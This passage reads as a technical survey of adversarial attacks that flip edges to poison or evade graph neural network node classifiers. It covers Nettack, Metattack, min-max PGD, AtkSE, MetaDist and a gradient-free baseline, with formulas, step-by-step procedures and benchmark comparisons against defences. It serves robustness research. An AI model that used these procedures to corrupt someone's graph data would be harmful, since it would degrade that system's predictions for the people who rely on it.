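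These experiments compare solvers with one another. They don't measure how often PGD or PRBCD finds an attack when one exists. For deletions on Cora, this would be easy to measure by running PGD on every node that the solver proves vulnerable and counting the failures. A solver could also check the counts from MiBTack, Zhang and colleagues' search for the fewest flips. If MiBTack succeeds with three deletions and the solver proves that no two deletions are enough, three is the minimum.

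### Certificates and attacks on whole graphs

Certificates for single nodes give only a loose limit on attacks against many nodes. Suppose two nodes can each be misclassified with one edge flip, but no single flip misclassifies both. With a budget of one flip, neither node gets a certificate, so the lower limit on accuracy across the two is zero, even though an attacker can cause only one error. Even a perfect solver for single nodes would therefore not give $a^*$ for a global attack, because the constraints would have to cover all nodes at once.

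The GCN poses a further problem because its weights depend on node degrees. Hojny and colleagues point out that deleting an edge three steps from the target can still affect it in a two-layer GCN, whereas in their own networks only edges within two steps matter. Faster methods can calculate a cautious limit for GCNs, but they may fail to certify a node that is safe, and the most advanced one for edge changes covers only deletions. Gosch and colleagues' certificates cover only randomised versions of the models, so they give no limit for PGD's attack on the originals.

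An attacker can also target the certificates. Akhondzadeh and colleagues used EvA to reduce the number of nodes for which such a randomised model's prediction was guaranteed to withstand three deleted edges. The remaining guarantees were still valid, but with a budget of 5 percent on Cora-ML, the share of nodes with a certified correct prediction fell below the accuracy of a network that ignores all links. The model's ordinary accuracy did not change, so a check against labelled nodes would not have revealed the attack.

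### Whether true gradients are "almost optimal"

Gradient-based attacks do not generally come close to the best possible edge changes. On Cora-ML with a budget of 5 percent, PRBCD did about half the damage that EvA showed was possible, even though PRBCD had the true gradients of the plain GCN it attacked. Gradient-based attacks do come close for many single nodes in sparse graphs. On Cora, MiBTack needed 1.3 flips per target, and one flip is the minimum needed to change a correct prediction.

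The exact solvers cover only small networks with few candidate edges, and EvA gives only a lower bound on how far gradient attacks fall short of the optimum. No optimum is known for a global attack that can add any edge to Cora, Pubmed or ogbn-arxiv, so it is unknown how close PGD, PRBCD or EvA comes to the best possible edge changes there.

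## Experiments with surrogate models and retraining

Most of the attacks described so far ran on the victim model itself. A gray-box attacker instead trains a surrogate, looks for edge flips that mislead it, and makes the same flips in the real graph. This relies on transfer, the tendency of different models to fail on the same input. If the operator trains the victim only after the attacker changes the graph, the flips must still mislead a different model that has been trained on the altered graph.

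### Nettack

Zügner and colleagues designed Nettack for a single target node $t$. The surrogate is their simplified GCN, with class scores $\hat A^2XW$. The attacker trains it once on the clean graph and then raises

$$L_s = \max_{c\neq y}\,[\hat A^2XW]_{tc} - [\hat A^2XW]_{ty},$$

where $y$ is the target's present class. This is the target's margin with the sign reversed, so the surrogate misclassifies the target once $L_s$ is positive. The softmax can be left out because it shifts all log-probabilities of a node by the same amount.

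Nettack computes the effect of each edge flip exactly. Written out, an entry of $\hat A^2$ is

$$[\hat A^2]_{tj} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_t\,\tilde d_j}}\sum_k \frac{\tilde A_{tk}\tilde A_{kj}}{\tilde d_k}.$$

When the attacker flips the pair $m$–$n$, only the terms with $k=m$ and $k=n$ in the sum can change, so the update takes constant time.

In the earlier example, paper $v$ had one link, to $u$, and the attacker linked it to $w$, a paper from another field whose only existing link was to a paper $x$. Suppose that the words of both $w$ and $x$ favour the rival class by three points. On the clean graph, the surrogate gives $v$ a margin of 1. After the flip, the row of $\hat A^2$ for $v$ has weights of about 0.39 for $v$ itself, 0.34 for $u$, 0.22 for $w$ and 0.14 for $x$, and the margin is about −0.35. The gradient at the clean graph predicts a drop of 2.9 points, more than twice the actual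 drop of 1.35.

In each round, Nettack scores all permitted edge flips and word changes and makes the best one. Papers often list it among the gradient-based attacks, but it uses gradients only for word changes, not to choose edges. Zügner and colleagues plotted gradients against actual changes in the loss and found that the two often didn't match, with some gradients having the wrong sign.

A flip is permitted only if it barely alters the distribution of node degrees. Zügner and colleagues assume that the number of nodes with degree $d$ falls roughly as $d^{-\alpha}$. They fit $\alpha$ to the original degrees, to the altered degrees and to both sets combined, and compare the log-likelihoods $l$:

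$$\Lambda = 2\,l(\text{original}) + 2\,l(\text{altered}) - 2\,l(\text{combined}).$$

$\Lambda$ is close to zero when one exponent describes the original and altered graphs as well as two separate exponents do. Nettack requires $\Lambda < 0.004$, a threshold that two independent samples from the same distribution would fail 95 percent of the time. The rule is less strict than this suggests, because the altered graph keeps almost all of the original degrees and is far from an independent sample. Zügner and Günnemann later found that the same rule hardly reduced the damage from Metattack.

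In the original experiments, Zügner and colleagues attacked 40 targets that the surrogate had classified correctly in each of five data splits. The budget for each target was its number of edges plus two. They then trained the victim models on the altered graphs. The table gives the percentage of targets that the victims still classified correctly. The column network is another GNN, and DeepWalk learns from random walks along the edges without using features.

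| Attack | Cora-ML, GCN | Cora-ML, column network | Cora-ML, DeepWalk | Polblogs, GCN | Polblogs, column network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 84 | 82 | 93 | 92 |
| Random links to other classes | 61 | 52 | 46 | 36 | 56 |
| Gradient attack | 3 | 18 | 10 | 41 | 55 |
| Nettack | 1 | 17 | 2 | 6 | 47 |
| Nettack, through neighbours only | 67 | 68 | 59 | 86 | 62 |

On Cora-ML, exact scoring beat the gradient attack by only two points against a GCN, so the mismatches in the gradient did little harm there. They did a lot of harm on the denser Polblogs graph, where the gradient attack did worse than random links. Nettack's flips transferred well, considering that it computed them on a model without a ReLU and didn't account for retraining.

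However, the budget was generous. A paper with one link could receive three false ones, and a blog with 100 links could receive 102. In one part of their 2026 benchmark, Ngo and colleagues measured success rates of 17 to 65 percent for Nettack. The 2018 results show that transfer is possible, but they are a poor guide to how often an attacker with one or two flips would succeed.

Nettack's direct attacks still did considerable damage when the attacker saw only the 10% of the graph closest to the target, but its attacks through neighbours needed about 75% of the graph.

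### Differentiating through training

Nettack ignores the fact that the victim will learn from the altered graph. Metattack, which Zügner and Günnemann published a year later, tackles the nested problem of poisoning directly. An exact solution to the inner problem, the training, is out of reach for a neural network. Metattack replaces it with $T$ steps of gradient descent:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t, A).$$

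The final weights $\theta_T$ are now a differentiable function of the graph. If $L$ is the loss the attacker wants to raise, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dL(\theta_T,A)}{dA} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_T}\,\frac{d\theta_T}{dA}.$$

This is the meta-gradient. The term $\partial L/\partial A$ is the ordinary gradient with the weights fixed, the one PGD uses. The rest measures how a change to the graph alters the weights that training arrives at. To compute it, the attacker unrolls the training, which means following the dependence on $A$ through every step:

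$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{dA} = \frac{d\theta_t}{dA} - \alpha\left(\frac{\partial^2 L_{\text{train}}}{\partial\theta\,\partial A} + \frac{\partial^2 L_{\text{train}}}{\partial\theta^2}\,\frac{d\theta_t}{dA}\right), \qquad \frac{d\theta_0}{dA}=0.$$

The ordinary gradient leaves out an edge's effect on the trained weights, as an invented example with one weight $\theta$ and one edge value $a$ shows. Let the training loss be $\tfrac12(\theta-a)^2$, let $\theta$ start at 0, and let the step size be 1/2. After one, two and three steps, $\theta$ equals $0.5a$, $0.75a$ and $0.875a$. Suppose the attacker wants $\theta$ to be large, so his loss is $L=\theta$. With the weight held fixed, the gradient of $L$ with respect to $a$ is zero because $L$ does not contain $a$. The meta-gradient after three steps is 0.875.

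The attack then runs as follows.

1. The attacker gives the surrogate random starting weights and trains it on the current graph for 100 steps.
2. He backpropagates through all 100 steps and obtains a meta-gradient for every pair of nodes.
3. He reverses the sign for pairs that already have an edge.
4. He flips the permitted pair with the highest score and returns to step 1 until he has spent the budget.

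Jin and colleagues note that Metattack trains its surrogate in the same way as Nettack. The Meta-Train variant uses the attack loss on the labelled nodes, and Meta-Self uses the attack loss on predicted labels.

On Cora-ML, a budget of 5 percent allows 399 flips, which require about 40,000 training steps, each with a backward pass. The attacker has to store the weights from every step of the current training run and a gradient for every pair of nodes. Zügner and Günnemann put the limit for an ordinary graphics card at roughly 20,000 nodes.

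### What Metattack achieved

Two approximations avoid the second derivatives. The first-order version treats the trained weights as constants, which leaves only $\partial L/\partial A$. The other version adds up the ordinary gradients from all training steps:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\lambda\,\nabla_A L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t,A) + (1-\lambda)\,\nabla_A L_{\text{self}}(\theta_t,A)\Big),$$

where $L_{\text{self}}$ is the loss on the predicted labels and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The table gives the misclassification rate, in percent, of GCNs trained on the altered graphs, with a budget of 5 percent of the edges.

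| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 28.5 | 6.4 |
| DICE | 18.0 | 28.9 | 11.2 |
| First-order | 17.2 | 28.3 | 7.8 |
| Summed gradients, labelled nodes only | 21.8 | 31.9 | 11.9 |
| Meta-Train | 22.0 | 30.3 | 16.3 |
| Meta-Self | 24.5 | 34.6 | 22.5 |
| Meta-gradient with the true labels | 21.0 | 34.2 | 25.6 |

Without the derivative through training, the attack did less damage than DICE's random flips. The summed gradients recovered much of the effect on the two citation graphs. The results for summed gradients are reported to one decimal place but are less certain than that, because a second table in the same paper gives 22.5 instead of 20.7 percent on Cora-ML for the version with $\lambda = 0.5$.

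On Cora-ML, an attacker who knew the true labels of all nodes did 3.5 points less damage than Meta-Self, although the same flips were available to both. The attacker's greedy search on meta-gradients therefore missed a set of flips that would have done at least 3.5 points more damage.

On Cora-ML, Meta-Self raised the error by only 0.4 points with a budget of 1 percent of the edges, but by 7.9 points with 5 percent and 17.9 points with 10 percent. When Xu and colleagues used PGD to attack a fixed GCN, by contrast, the first flips did the most damage. A few false links apparently do little harm to a victim model that is retrained, but the damage grows once there are enough of them to distort the training. On Polblogs, however, a budget of 1 percent raised the error by 5 points.

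Zügner and Günnemann also separated the effect of the graph from that of the weights. They trained one GCN on clean Cora-ML and another on a version with a quarter of the edges altered, then swapped the graphs. With the clean weights, accuracy was 85 percent on the clean graph and 83 percent on the altered one. With the weights trained on the altered graph, accuracy on the clean graph was 52 percent. Nearly all the damage came through training, so an operator who checked the altered graph with an old model would have seen little drop in accuracy.

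About 71 percent of Metattack's edge flips added links between different classes, and 15 percent deleted links within a class. That pattern alone can't explain the damage, since DICE follows it too and does less harm. Zügner and Günnemann left open what makes Metattack's edges so harmful.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Everything Perturbed All at Once*, reduced the time and memory required with an attack called DGA. They give every edge a probability, as PGD does with its flips, and replace the 100 training steps with a single step from weights trained on the clean graph. They update all the probabilities together after each step and sample the flips at the end. On Cora, the faster variant of DGA took 15 seconds and 1.6 GB of memory, compared with 172 seconds and 22 GB for Meta-Self. In the same test, summed gradients used 13 GB but took 692 seconds.

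DGA's performance relative to Meta-Self varied more than the claim of "nearly equivalent attack performance" suggests. At a 5 percent budget, DGA was the weaker attack. It left a GCN with 78.1 percent accuracy on Cora and 87.0 percent on Polblogs, compared with 75.5 and 76.4 percent for Meta-Self. At a 1 percent budget on Cora, DGA was stronger, leaving the GCN with 79.9 percent accuracy, compared with 82.1 percent for Meta-Self.

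The faster variant also ignores the derivative through its one training step, yet it beat the variant that approximates this derivative in seven of nine tests. This is hard to reconcile with the failure of first-order gradients in Metattack. DGA chooses its flips jointly and can revise them, which may make up for a cruder gradient, but the experiments do not isolate this effect.

### The min-max attack

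Xu and colleagues adapted PGD to victims that retrain. With $f$ for an attack loss that is low when the attack succeeds, they solve

$$\min_{s\in\mathcal S}\ \max_{W}\ f(s,W).$$

In the min-max attack, the attacker looks for edge flips that work well even against the weights that best resist them. The attacker alternates 20 gradient steps on the weights with one PGD step on the fractional flips, and samples whole edges at the end. Unlike Metattack, the min-max attack does not differentiate through training, keeps the weights from one round to the next, and can reduce a flip it has already begun.

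Leaving out that derivative has a justification here. If $W^*(s)$ is the exact solution of the inner problem, the total derivative of the loss is

$$\frac{d}{ds}f(s,W^*(s)) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial s} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial W}\frac{dW^*}{ds},$$

and $\partial f/\partial W$ is zero at an unconstrained maximum. The indirect term disappears because the attack and the training use the same loss. In Meta-Self they use different losses on different nodes, so the term remains. Twenty steps reach the maximum only approximately, which makes the ordinary gradient an approximation in practice.

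Xu and colleagues also point out that $\max_W \min_s f \le \min_s \max_W f$, so an attacker who changes the graph after the weights are set does at least as well as one who must change it before training. A model that is retrained on the changed graph is therefore at least as hard to attack as one with fixed weights, provided that retraining finds good weights.

The table compares the attacks at a budget of 5 percent of the edges. It gives misclassification rates in percent.

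| Attack | Cora, fixed | Cora, retrained | Citeseer, fixed | Citeseer, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Self | 22.7 | 29.6 | 31.2 | 39.7 |
| Min-max, cross-entropy | 26.4 | 30.8 | 34.1 | 37.5 |
| Min-max, margin loss | 26.0 | 30.5 | 34.7 | 39.6 |

The min-max attack won by 1.2 points on retrained Cora models and lost by 0.1 points on Citeseer, where the cross-entropy version trailed by 2.2 points. Xu and colleagues warn that the comparison is "not quite fair", because the retrained weights come from the alternating procedure and may be suboptimal. Poor training raises the error even if the flips are harmless. It would also explain why the retrained models did worse than the fixed ones, although retraining should help the victim. Training fresh GCNs to convergence on each altered graph, and on the clean graph for comparison, would show how much of the error the flips cause.

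In *Surrogate as Teacher*, a later AAAI conference paper, Peng and Xu (2026) reran older attacks, including PGD, at a budget of 5 percent and trained each victim from scratch. After PGD with cross-entropy, a GCN's accuracy on Cora was 83.7 percent, one point higher than on the clean graph. With the margin loss, it fell by 2.3 points. In earlier tests by Xu and colleagues, which kept the weights fixed, the same budget had lowered the GCN's accuracy by almost 10 points. The set-ups differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that retraining undoes most of the damage from PGD attacks optimized against fixed weights.

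### Errors in surrogate gradients

Metattack ranks millions of node pairs by the surrogate's gradient. In *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, Liu and colleagues identify three sources of error in this gradient, and their attack, AtkSE, includes a correction for each.

The gradient gives the slope only at the start of an edge flip, so AtkSE averages the slope along the way, much as integrated gradients do. It shortlists the 64 pairs with the largest usable gradients, sets each edge value to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 in turn, and averages the gradients. The weights stay fixed throughout, so the average doesn't account for the retraining that follows a real flip. The experiment with swapped graphs suggests that most of the damage occurs during retraining.

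**Random starting weights.** Liu and colleagues trained the surrogate 500 times on the same graph and recorded the gradients of two candidate edges. The averages were about 0.007 and 0.004, and flipping the edge with the larger average did more damage. But the values varied so much between runs that the weaker edge sometimes came out ahead. An attacker who trains once per flip will then pick the wrong one. Averaging over many surrogates would help but multiplies the cost, so AtkSE reuses the gradients from earlier rounds:

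$$G_t = g_t + 0.8\,G_{t-1},$$

where $g_t$ is the new gradient and $G_t$ is the one used for ranking. If the noise in successive rounds is independent, this reduces its spread to a third, as much as averaging nine surrogates would. The price is that old gradients describe graphs with fewer flips.

On Citeseer, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the features around a candidate edge visibly changed the edge's gradient but hardly affected the GCN's accuracy. AtkSE averages the gradient over five noisy copies of the features.

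The table gives the accuracy of retrained GCNs in percent, so lower values mean a stronger attack. The budget is 5 percent of the edges.

| Attack | Cora | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | 84.0 | 69.9 | 95.4 |
| Meta-Self | 75.8 | 76.2 | 60.4 | 75.8 |
| AtkSE | 73.7 | 74.0 | 59.5 | 71.5 |
| AtkSE without averaging along the flip | 74.6 | 75.3 | 60.4 | 72.4 |
| AtkSE without earlier gradients | 75.2 | 74.7 | 60.3 | 71.8 |
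| AtkSE without noisy copies | 74.5 | 75.1 | 60.0 | 72.0 |

Together, the three corrections gained 0.9 to 4.3 points over Meta-Self. Removing any one of them reduced the gain by 0.3 to 1.5 points, with standard deviations of up to 1 point. Liu and colleagues rank the reuse of earlier gradients as the most important correction, but for GCNs this holds only on Cora. Against GraphSAGE, a GNN that combines neighbours differently, AtkSE gained 1.6 points on Cora and 0.1 on Citeseer, but lost 1.5 on Polblogs.

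The gradient therefore does contain errors, but correcting them helped only modestly, and not on every dataset. When Peng and Xu ran the published code of both attacks, AtkSE was 5.2 points stronger than Meta-Self on Cora-ML and 1.9 points weaker on Cora.

### A different loss for poisoning

Peng and Xu examined the attack loss as the source of the weakness. Meta-Self raises the cross-entropy, which wastes edge flips on nodes the model already misclassifies. Geisler and colleagues had found the same problem in attacks on fixed models. GraD, a poisoning attack, reduced this waste by lowering the probability of the predicted class instead of its logarithm.

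Peng and Xu's attack, MetaDist, compares two surrogates. A teacher, first trained on the clean graph, assigns probabilities $p_c$ to the classes of each unlabelled node. A student, trained on the altered graph, assigns $q_c$. The attacker raises the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student has moved from the teacher:

$$L = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{i\in U}\sum_c q_{ic}\ln\frac{q_{ic}}{p_{ic}},$$

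where $U$ is the set of unlabelled nodes. The teacher's probabilities also carry its doubts about a node, which a single predicted label does not.

The following values are the magnitudes of each loss's gradient with respect to the student's scores when there are two classes and the teacher assigns 95 percent probability to the correct one.

| Student's probability for the right class | Cross-entropy | GraD's loss | Reverse divergence |
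|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.90 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 0.35 | 1.30 | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.47 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The reverse divergence has its largest gradient at nodes that have just crossed the decision boundary. The attack therefore keeps moving these nodes until they are misclassified fairly confidently, which should help the errors persist when another model is trained. Peng and Xu report that most of MetaDist's errors were confident, while GraD's clustered near the boundary. They also argue that the larger gradients improve the signal-to-noise ratio. That argument is unconvincing, because multiplying a loss by ten also multiplies the noise by ten and leaves the ranking of the edges unchanged. The shape of the loss curve is the more plausible cause.

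The teacher is trained on the clean graph, so it becomes outdated as flips accumulate. After each flip, MetaDist moves the teacher's weights one small step using the student's last training gradient, then recomputes the teacher's predictions on the current graph. Fully retraining the teacher would make it identical to the student, leaving no differences to compare.

The table gives the accuracy of GCNs trained on the altered graphs, in percent, with a budget of 5 percent of the edges.

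| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Polblogs | Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 72.1 | 95.2 | 85.6 |
| Meta-Self | 75.2 | 68.3 | 77.6 | 80.6 |
| AtkSE | 77.2 | 65.2 | 76.0 | 75.4 |
| GraD | 69.5 | 60.5 | 74.4 | 79.9 |
| MetaDist | 67.2 | 57.6 | 68.1 | 73.8 |
| MetaDist with the ordinary divergence | 75.0 | 67.4 | 75.0 | 78.6 |
| MetaDist with an unchanging teacher | 68.4 | 61.5 | 72.4 | 76.3 |

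MetaDist did twice as much damage as Meta-Self on Cora and almost four times as much on Citeseer. Most of this gain comes from the loss function. With the ordinary divergence, which swaps the roles of $p$ and $q$ and again favours nodes that are already misclassified, MetaDist was hardly better than Meta-Self on Cora. Soft labels and an adapting teacher therefore help little without a suitable loss. Adapting the teacher added 1 to 4 points to the damage.

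These results also show that, on Cora, the earlier Meta-Self attack caused at most half the damage possible with the same budget. It fell short because of its choice of objective, not because it lacked access to the victim's weights.

GraD's figures may be unreliable, though. With a budget of 5 percent, GraD lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora by 13.3 points in Peng and Xu's tests but by only 1.3 points in those by Liu, Wang and colleagues. Liu, Wang and colleagues note that they used only the largest connected component, whereas GraD's inventors had tested it on the whole graph. This probably does not explain a tenfold difference. Until someone reruns MetaDist independently, its lead rests on one set of experiments.

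Peng and Xu also trained three defended models on the altered graphs. On Cora, MetaDist lowered the accuracy of ProGNN from 85.0 to 78.7 percent and that of RGCN from 83.6 to 71.8 percent. The attack was non-adaptive, so an adaptive one could probably lower accuracy further.

### When the victim has a different architecture

Gray-box attacks achieve their strongest results when the surrogate closely resembles the victim model. *Uncertainty-Matching Graph Neural Networks to Defend Against Poisoning Attacks* (2020) attributes Metattack's power to this resemblance, since its surrogate is built like a GCN and trains on the same complete graph as the victim. Under Peng and Xu's definition of gray-box, the attacker may even know the victim's architecture. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a GCN and a graph attention network (GAT) lost when trained on a graph that the attacker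 had altered using a GCN surrogate and a 5 percent budget.

| Attack and source of the test | Cora, GCN | Cora, GAT | Citeseer, GCN | Citeseer, GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Self, Liu, Wang and colleagues | 8.2 | 0.5 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| Meta-Self, Peng and Xu | 7.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| MetaDist, Peng and Xu | 15.5 | 5.8 | 14.6 | 6.7 |

On Citeseer, Meta-Self had almost no effect on a GAT in either test. MetaDist transferred but lost more than half of its effect. Zügner and Günnemann's own results were just as uneven. Meta-Self raised the error of a column network on Cora-ML by 3.0 points, compared with 7.9 for a GCN. DeepWalk's error rose from 5 to 59 percent on Polblogs but did not rise on Citeseer. An attacker who has the training data but has to guess the architecture can therefore expect a much weaker attack than the results on GCNs suggest, and can't predict how much weaker.

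## Re-evaluations of how attack success is measured

Few researchers who propose an attack have measured how much less damage it does on an unfamiliar architecture. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Edge Perturbation for Graph Neural Network in Graph Data Augmentation*, list 11 attacks that change edges, 8 of which had been tested only on a GCN. Data splits, training procedures and the choice of target nodes also differed between papers. In May 2026, Ngo and colleagues reran six published attacks, along with a simple baseline of their own, under one protocol.

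### One protocol for all attacks

The study used 453,461 training runs on six graphs, 354,501 of them only to choose the models' settings. For each small graph, Ngo and colleagues drew five random splits, with 10 percent of the nodes for training, 10 percent for validation and 80 percent for testing. On each split they trained the victim with every combination in a grid of settings, 2,187 combinations for a GCN, and kept the one that did best on the clean validation nodes. They tuned the surrogates the same way on a smaller grid. They then trained the chosen victim three times and attacked 50 test nodes one by one, with budgets of one to five edges. Each success rate is therefore based on 750 attacks.

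In this gray-box test, the attackers did not know the victim's architecture. Every attack used a GCN as the surrogate except SGA, which used a GCN without nonlinearities and searched only a small subgraph around the target.

Tuning the victim model raised or lowered an attack's success rate by 5.2 percentage points on average, with changes ranging from −16.4 to +19.1 points. The best and worst published attacks on a Cora GCN are only 5.9 points apart at a budget of one edge, so an untuned victim can easily reverse a ranking. The tuning grid also included sum, mean and maximum aggregation over neighbours, so some of these victims differ from Kipf and Welling's network.

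### Rankings that depend on the victim and the graph

The table gives the success rates, in percent, of one-edge evasion attacks. PNA is a GNN that combines several ways of aggregating neighbours. Squirrel is a graph of Wikipedia pages in which most links join nodes of different classes, unlike in a citation graph. A dash marks attacks that did not finish.

| Attack | Cora, GCN | Cora, GraphSAGE | Cora, PNA | Squirrel, GCN | ogbn-arxiv, GCN |
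|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRBCD | 32.1 | 25.1 | 26.8 | 69.9 | 23.3 |
| Nettack | 29.6 | 22.0 | 28.5 | 1.9 | – |
| PGD | 29.3 | 24.0 | 26.8 | 47.7 | – |
| Fast Gradient Attack | 27.9 | 22.9 | 26.1 | 62.4 | – |
| SGA | 26.3 | 21.5 | 31.7 | 52.0 | 36.7 |
| Baseline without gradients | 13.2 | 15.9 | 33.2 | 24.9 | 16.0 |

PRBCD did best when the victim was a GCN like its surrogate. With a budget of one edge, it led in 4 of 12 combinations of citation graph and victim. With two to five edges, Nettack led in 36 of 48 cases, and PRBCD stayed ahead only against GCNs on Cora and Citeseer. Many of the gaps are small. For example, PRBCD led PGD by 2.8 points on the Cora GCN, but the standard deviations between runs were about 4 points.

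On graphs where linked nodes tend to differ, the ranking of the seven methods almost reversed. Nettack's average rank worsened from 1.6 on the citation graphs to 5.5, while the baseline's improved from 6.3 to 2.3. It is unclear why Nettack does so badly there. The other attacks' high success rates on Squirrel are also surprising, since Squirrel has about 42 edges per node and Cora has fewer than 2. A likely reason is that neighbours from many classes cancel one another out, which leaves even a well-linked node with a small margin.

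Only PRBCD, SGA and the baseline finished on ogbn-arxiv within the 120-hour limit. PGD and the Fast Gradient Attack ran out of memory. Nettack needed about 21 minutes per target for a single edge, compared with 13 seconds for PRBCD and half a second for SGA. With five edges, SGA fooled the GCN on 58.7 percent of the targets, PRBCD on 39.3 percent and the baseline on 36.7 percent. Geisler and colleagues had reached 92 percent with PRBCD on the same graph, using a budget of a quarter of the target's links, but their attack used the victim model's true gradients and they chose their targets differently. The new figures come from one data split and 150 attacks each.

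Poisoning worked somewhat better than evasion. With one edge, Nettack's average success rate over the three citation graphs and four undefended victims was 27.76 percent under evasion and 32.48 percent under poisoning. This is an increase of 4.72 percentage points, or 17 percent in relative terms, although Ngo and colleagues call it a relative increase of 4.72 percent. The rate rose by 5.9 points on Cora and 8.7 on Citeseer but fell by 0.9 on Pubmed.

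PGD's flips also remained effective after retraining, with a poisoning success rate of 31.7 percent on the Cora GCN. By contrast, retraining undid most of PGD's damage in the global attacks that Peng and Xu reran. A single false edge probably changes the training too little for the victim to adapt to it. Retraining also adds some noise, because a fifth of the targets are nodes that the victim barely classified correctly, and a second training run may misclassify some of them even if the graph is unchanged. The published procedure doesn't include a control run on the clean graph to measure how many.

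### Targets with many links

Zügner and colleagues attacked the ten correctly classified nodes with the highest margins, the ten with the lowest, and 20 random ones, and many later papers copied this choice. Few nodes in a citation graph have many links, so the targets include few of them. Ngo and colleagues took ten nodes from each of five groups: most links, fewest links, highest margin, lowest margin, and random. This lowered the success rates by 6.9 points on Cora, 7.5 on Citeseer and 15.0 on Pubmed. The largest drop was 26 points, for PRBCD against a GCN on Pubmed with three edges.

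Nodes with many links resisted nearly every attack. Under poisoning, success rates in this group ranged from 0.05 to 0.28 on the citation graphs, even against undefended victims. The next table gives a finer breakdown for evasion, showing the success rates of Nettack, the Fast Gradient Attack and PRBCD, in percent, averaged over the four undefended victims.

| Links of the target | Cora | Citeseer |
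|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 84 |
| 3 | 79 | 71 |
| 5 | 61 | 47 |
| 8 | 50 | 26 |
| 10 | 31 | 35 |
| 14 | 6 | 0 |

The decline is uneven above ten links. Attacks on Cora papers with 12 links succeed 47 percent of the time, with a standard deviation of 41 points, which suggests that very few of the targets had 12 links. Attacks on features show the same decline, from a 95 percent success rate for the nodes with the fewest links to 12 percent for those with the most.

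The GCN's formula predicts this dilution, but its size depends on how the attacker's budget is set. Ngo and colleagues allowed one to five edges for every target, regardless of its number of links, whereas Zügner and colleagues allowed as many flips as the target had links, plus two. A well-linked node is safe from an attacker who can make only a few connections, but may not be from one who can make fifty.

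The new selection has its own bias. On Cora, the ten test papers with the most links are about 0.5 percent of the test set but 20 percent of the targets. An average over the 50 targets therefore reflects neither the result for a typical paper nor the result for the target a sensible attacker would pick, so the rates for each group are more useful.

### A baseline without gradients

The baseline, L¹D-RND, trains no surrogate and needs no labels. For each change, the attacker tosses a coin to decide whether to add or remove an edge.

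- To add one, he draws a random sample of nodes that are not linked to the target and links the target to the sampled node with the most links.
- To remove one, he draws a sample of the target's original neighbours, adds up the absolute feature values of each neighbour and the nodes around it, and cuts the link to the neighbour with the largest total.

This took 0.17 seconds in total on 50 Cora targets, compared with 159 seconds for PRBCD. It was usually the weakest method against undefended models on citation graphs. Against defended models, it had the highest success rate in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. Each set of 45 combines three defences, three citation graphs and five budgets.

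The baseline's success depends heavily on the defence. It came first in 26 of 30 settings against GRAND, which trains on altered copies of the graph, but last in every setting against Jaccard-GCN, which filters edges by word similarity. Some of its wins are also too small to matter. On Pubmed, with a budget of one edge, it made GNNGuard misclassify 6.5 percent of the targets, compared with 2.5 to 4.3 percent for the published attacks, but its standard deviation was 4.6 points.

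Ngo and colleagues suggest that links to hubs bring in many messages from elsewhere in the graph, and that the defences target a different kind of false edge. Their ablation supports the first explanation, because a version of the baseline that only adds links often did better than the full one. The second is consistent with how they ran the published attacks, which optimised their flips on an undefended surrogate and so did not account for which edges a defence removes. The result is therefore a strong argument for including a low-compute baseline in every test of a defence, but a weak one against using gradients, since the attacks used gradients from the surrogate rather than the defended model.

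### Defences and the adaptive variant

GNNGuard was the most robust defence on the citation graphs. When allowed to change one edge, the seven methods made it misclassify about 5 percent of the targets under evasion and 6 percent under poisoning. These rates count only nodes that the defended model classified correctly before the attack, so a defence that reduces accuracy is not penalised. On Chameleon, another graph of Wikipedia pages, GNNGuard deleted every edge. Every attack then had a success rate of zero, as it would against any network that does not use the graph.

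An appendix to the benchmark misinterprets such figures. It lists the attacks' average success rates against each defence with a note that higher is better, and concludes that GRAND deteriorates on graphs where neighbours differ because its figure falls from 19.05 to 3.33 percent. That fall means the attacks did worse, and whether GRAND remains useful on those graphs depends on its clean accuracy, which a success rate doesn't measure.

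Most attackers in the benchmark did not know which defence they faced, but Ngo and colleagues also ran PRBCD directly on defended models and reported only "marginal differences" from the version that uses a surrogate. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that adaptive attacks cut the measured robustness of defences by 40 percent on average, but the two studies tested different things, so their results do not necessarily conflict.

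Ngo and colleagues ran PRBCD on the defended models without adapting it to them, whereas Mujkanovic and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and kept the strongest of several. If a defence hides its gradients, an unadapted PRBCD gains little from access to it, so one would expect a marginal difference whether the defence is weak or strong. The benchmark's comparison therefore does not show that adaptation is unimportant. It also used budgets of at most five edges and only about 1,500 of the 98,960 attack runs.

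For a budget of one edge, exhaustive search can replace gradients. Trying all 2,707 flips at each of the 750 Cora targets on the defended model would take about two million runs of a small network. This would give the exact success rate of the best direct attack on GNNGuard, and show how much of the 5 percent figure is due to robustness and how much is due to a failed search.

### Perturbations that change the right answer

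All these tests count a changed prediction as an error. That is reasonable for images, where a person can check that the altered picture still shows a cat, but nobody can check a citation graph by looking at it. If an attacker replaces a paper's only link with links to papers from another field, the new prediction may be the most sensible one given the graph. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) examines how often this happens.

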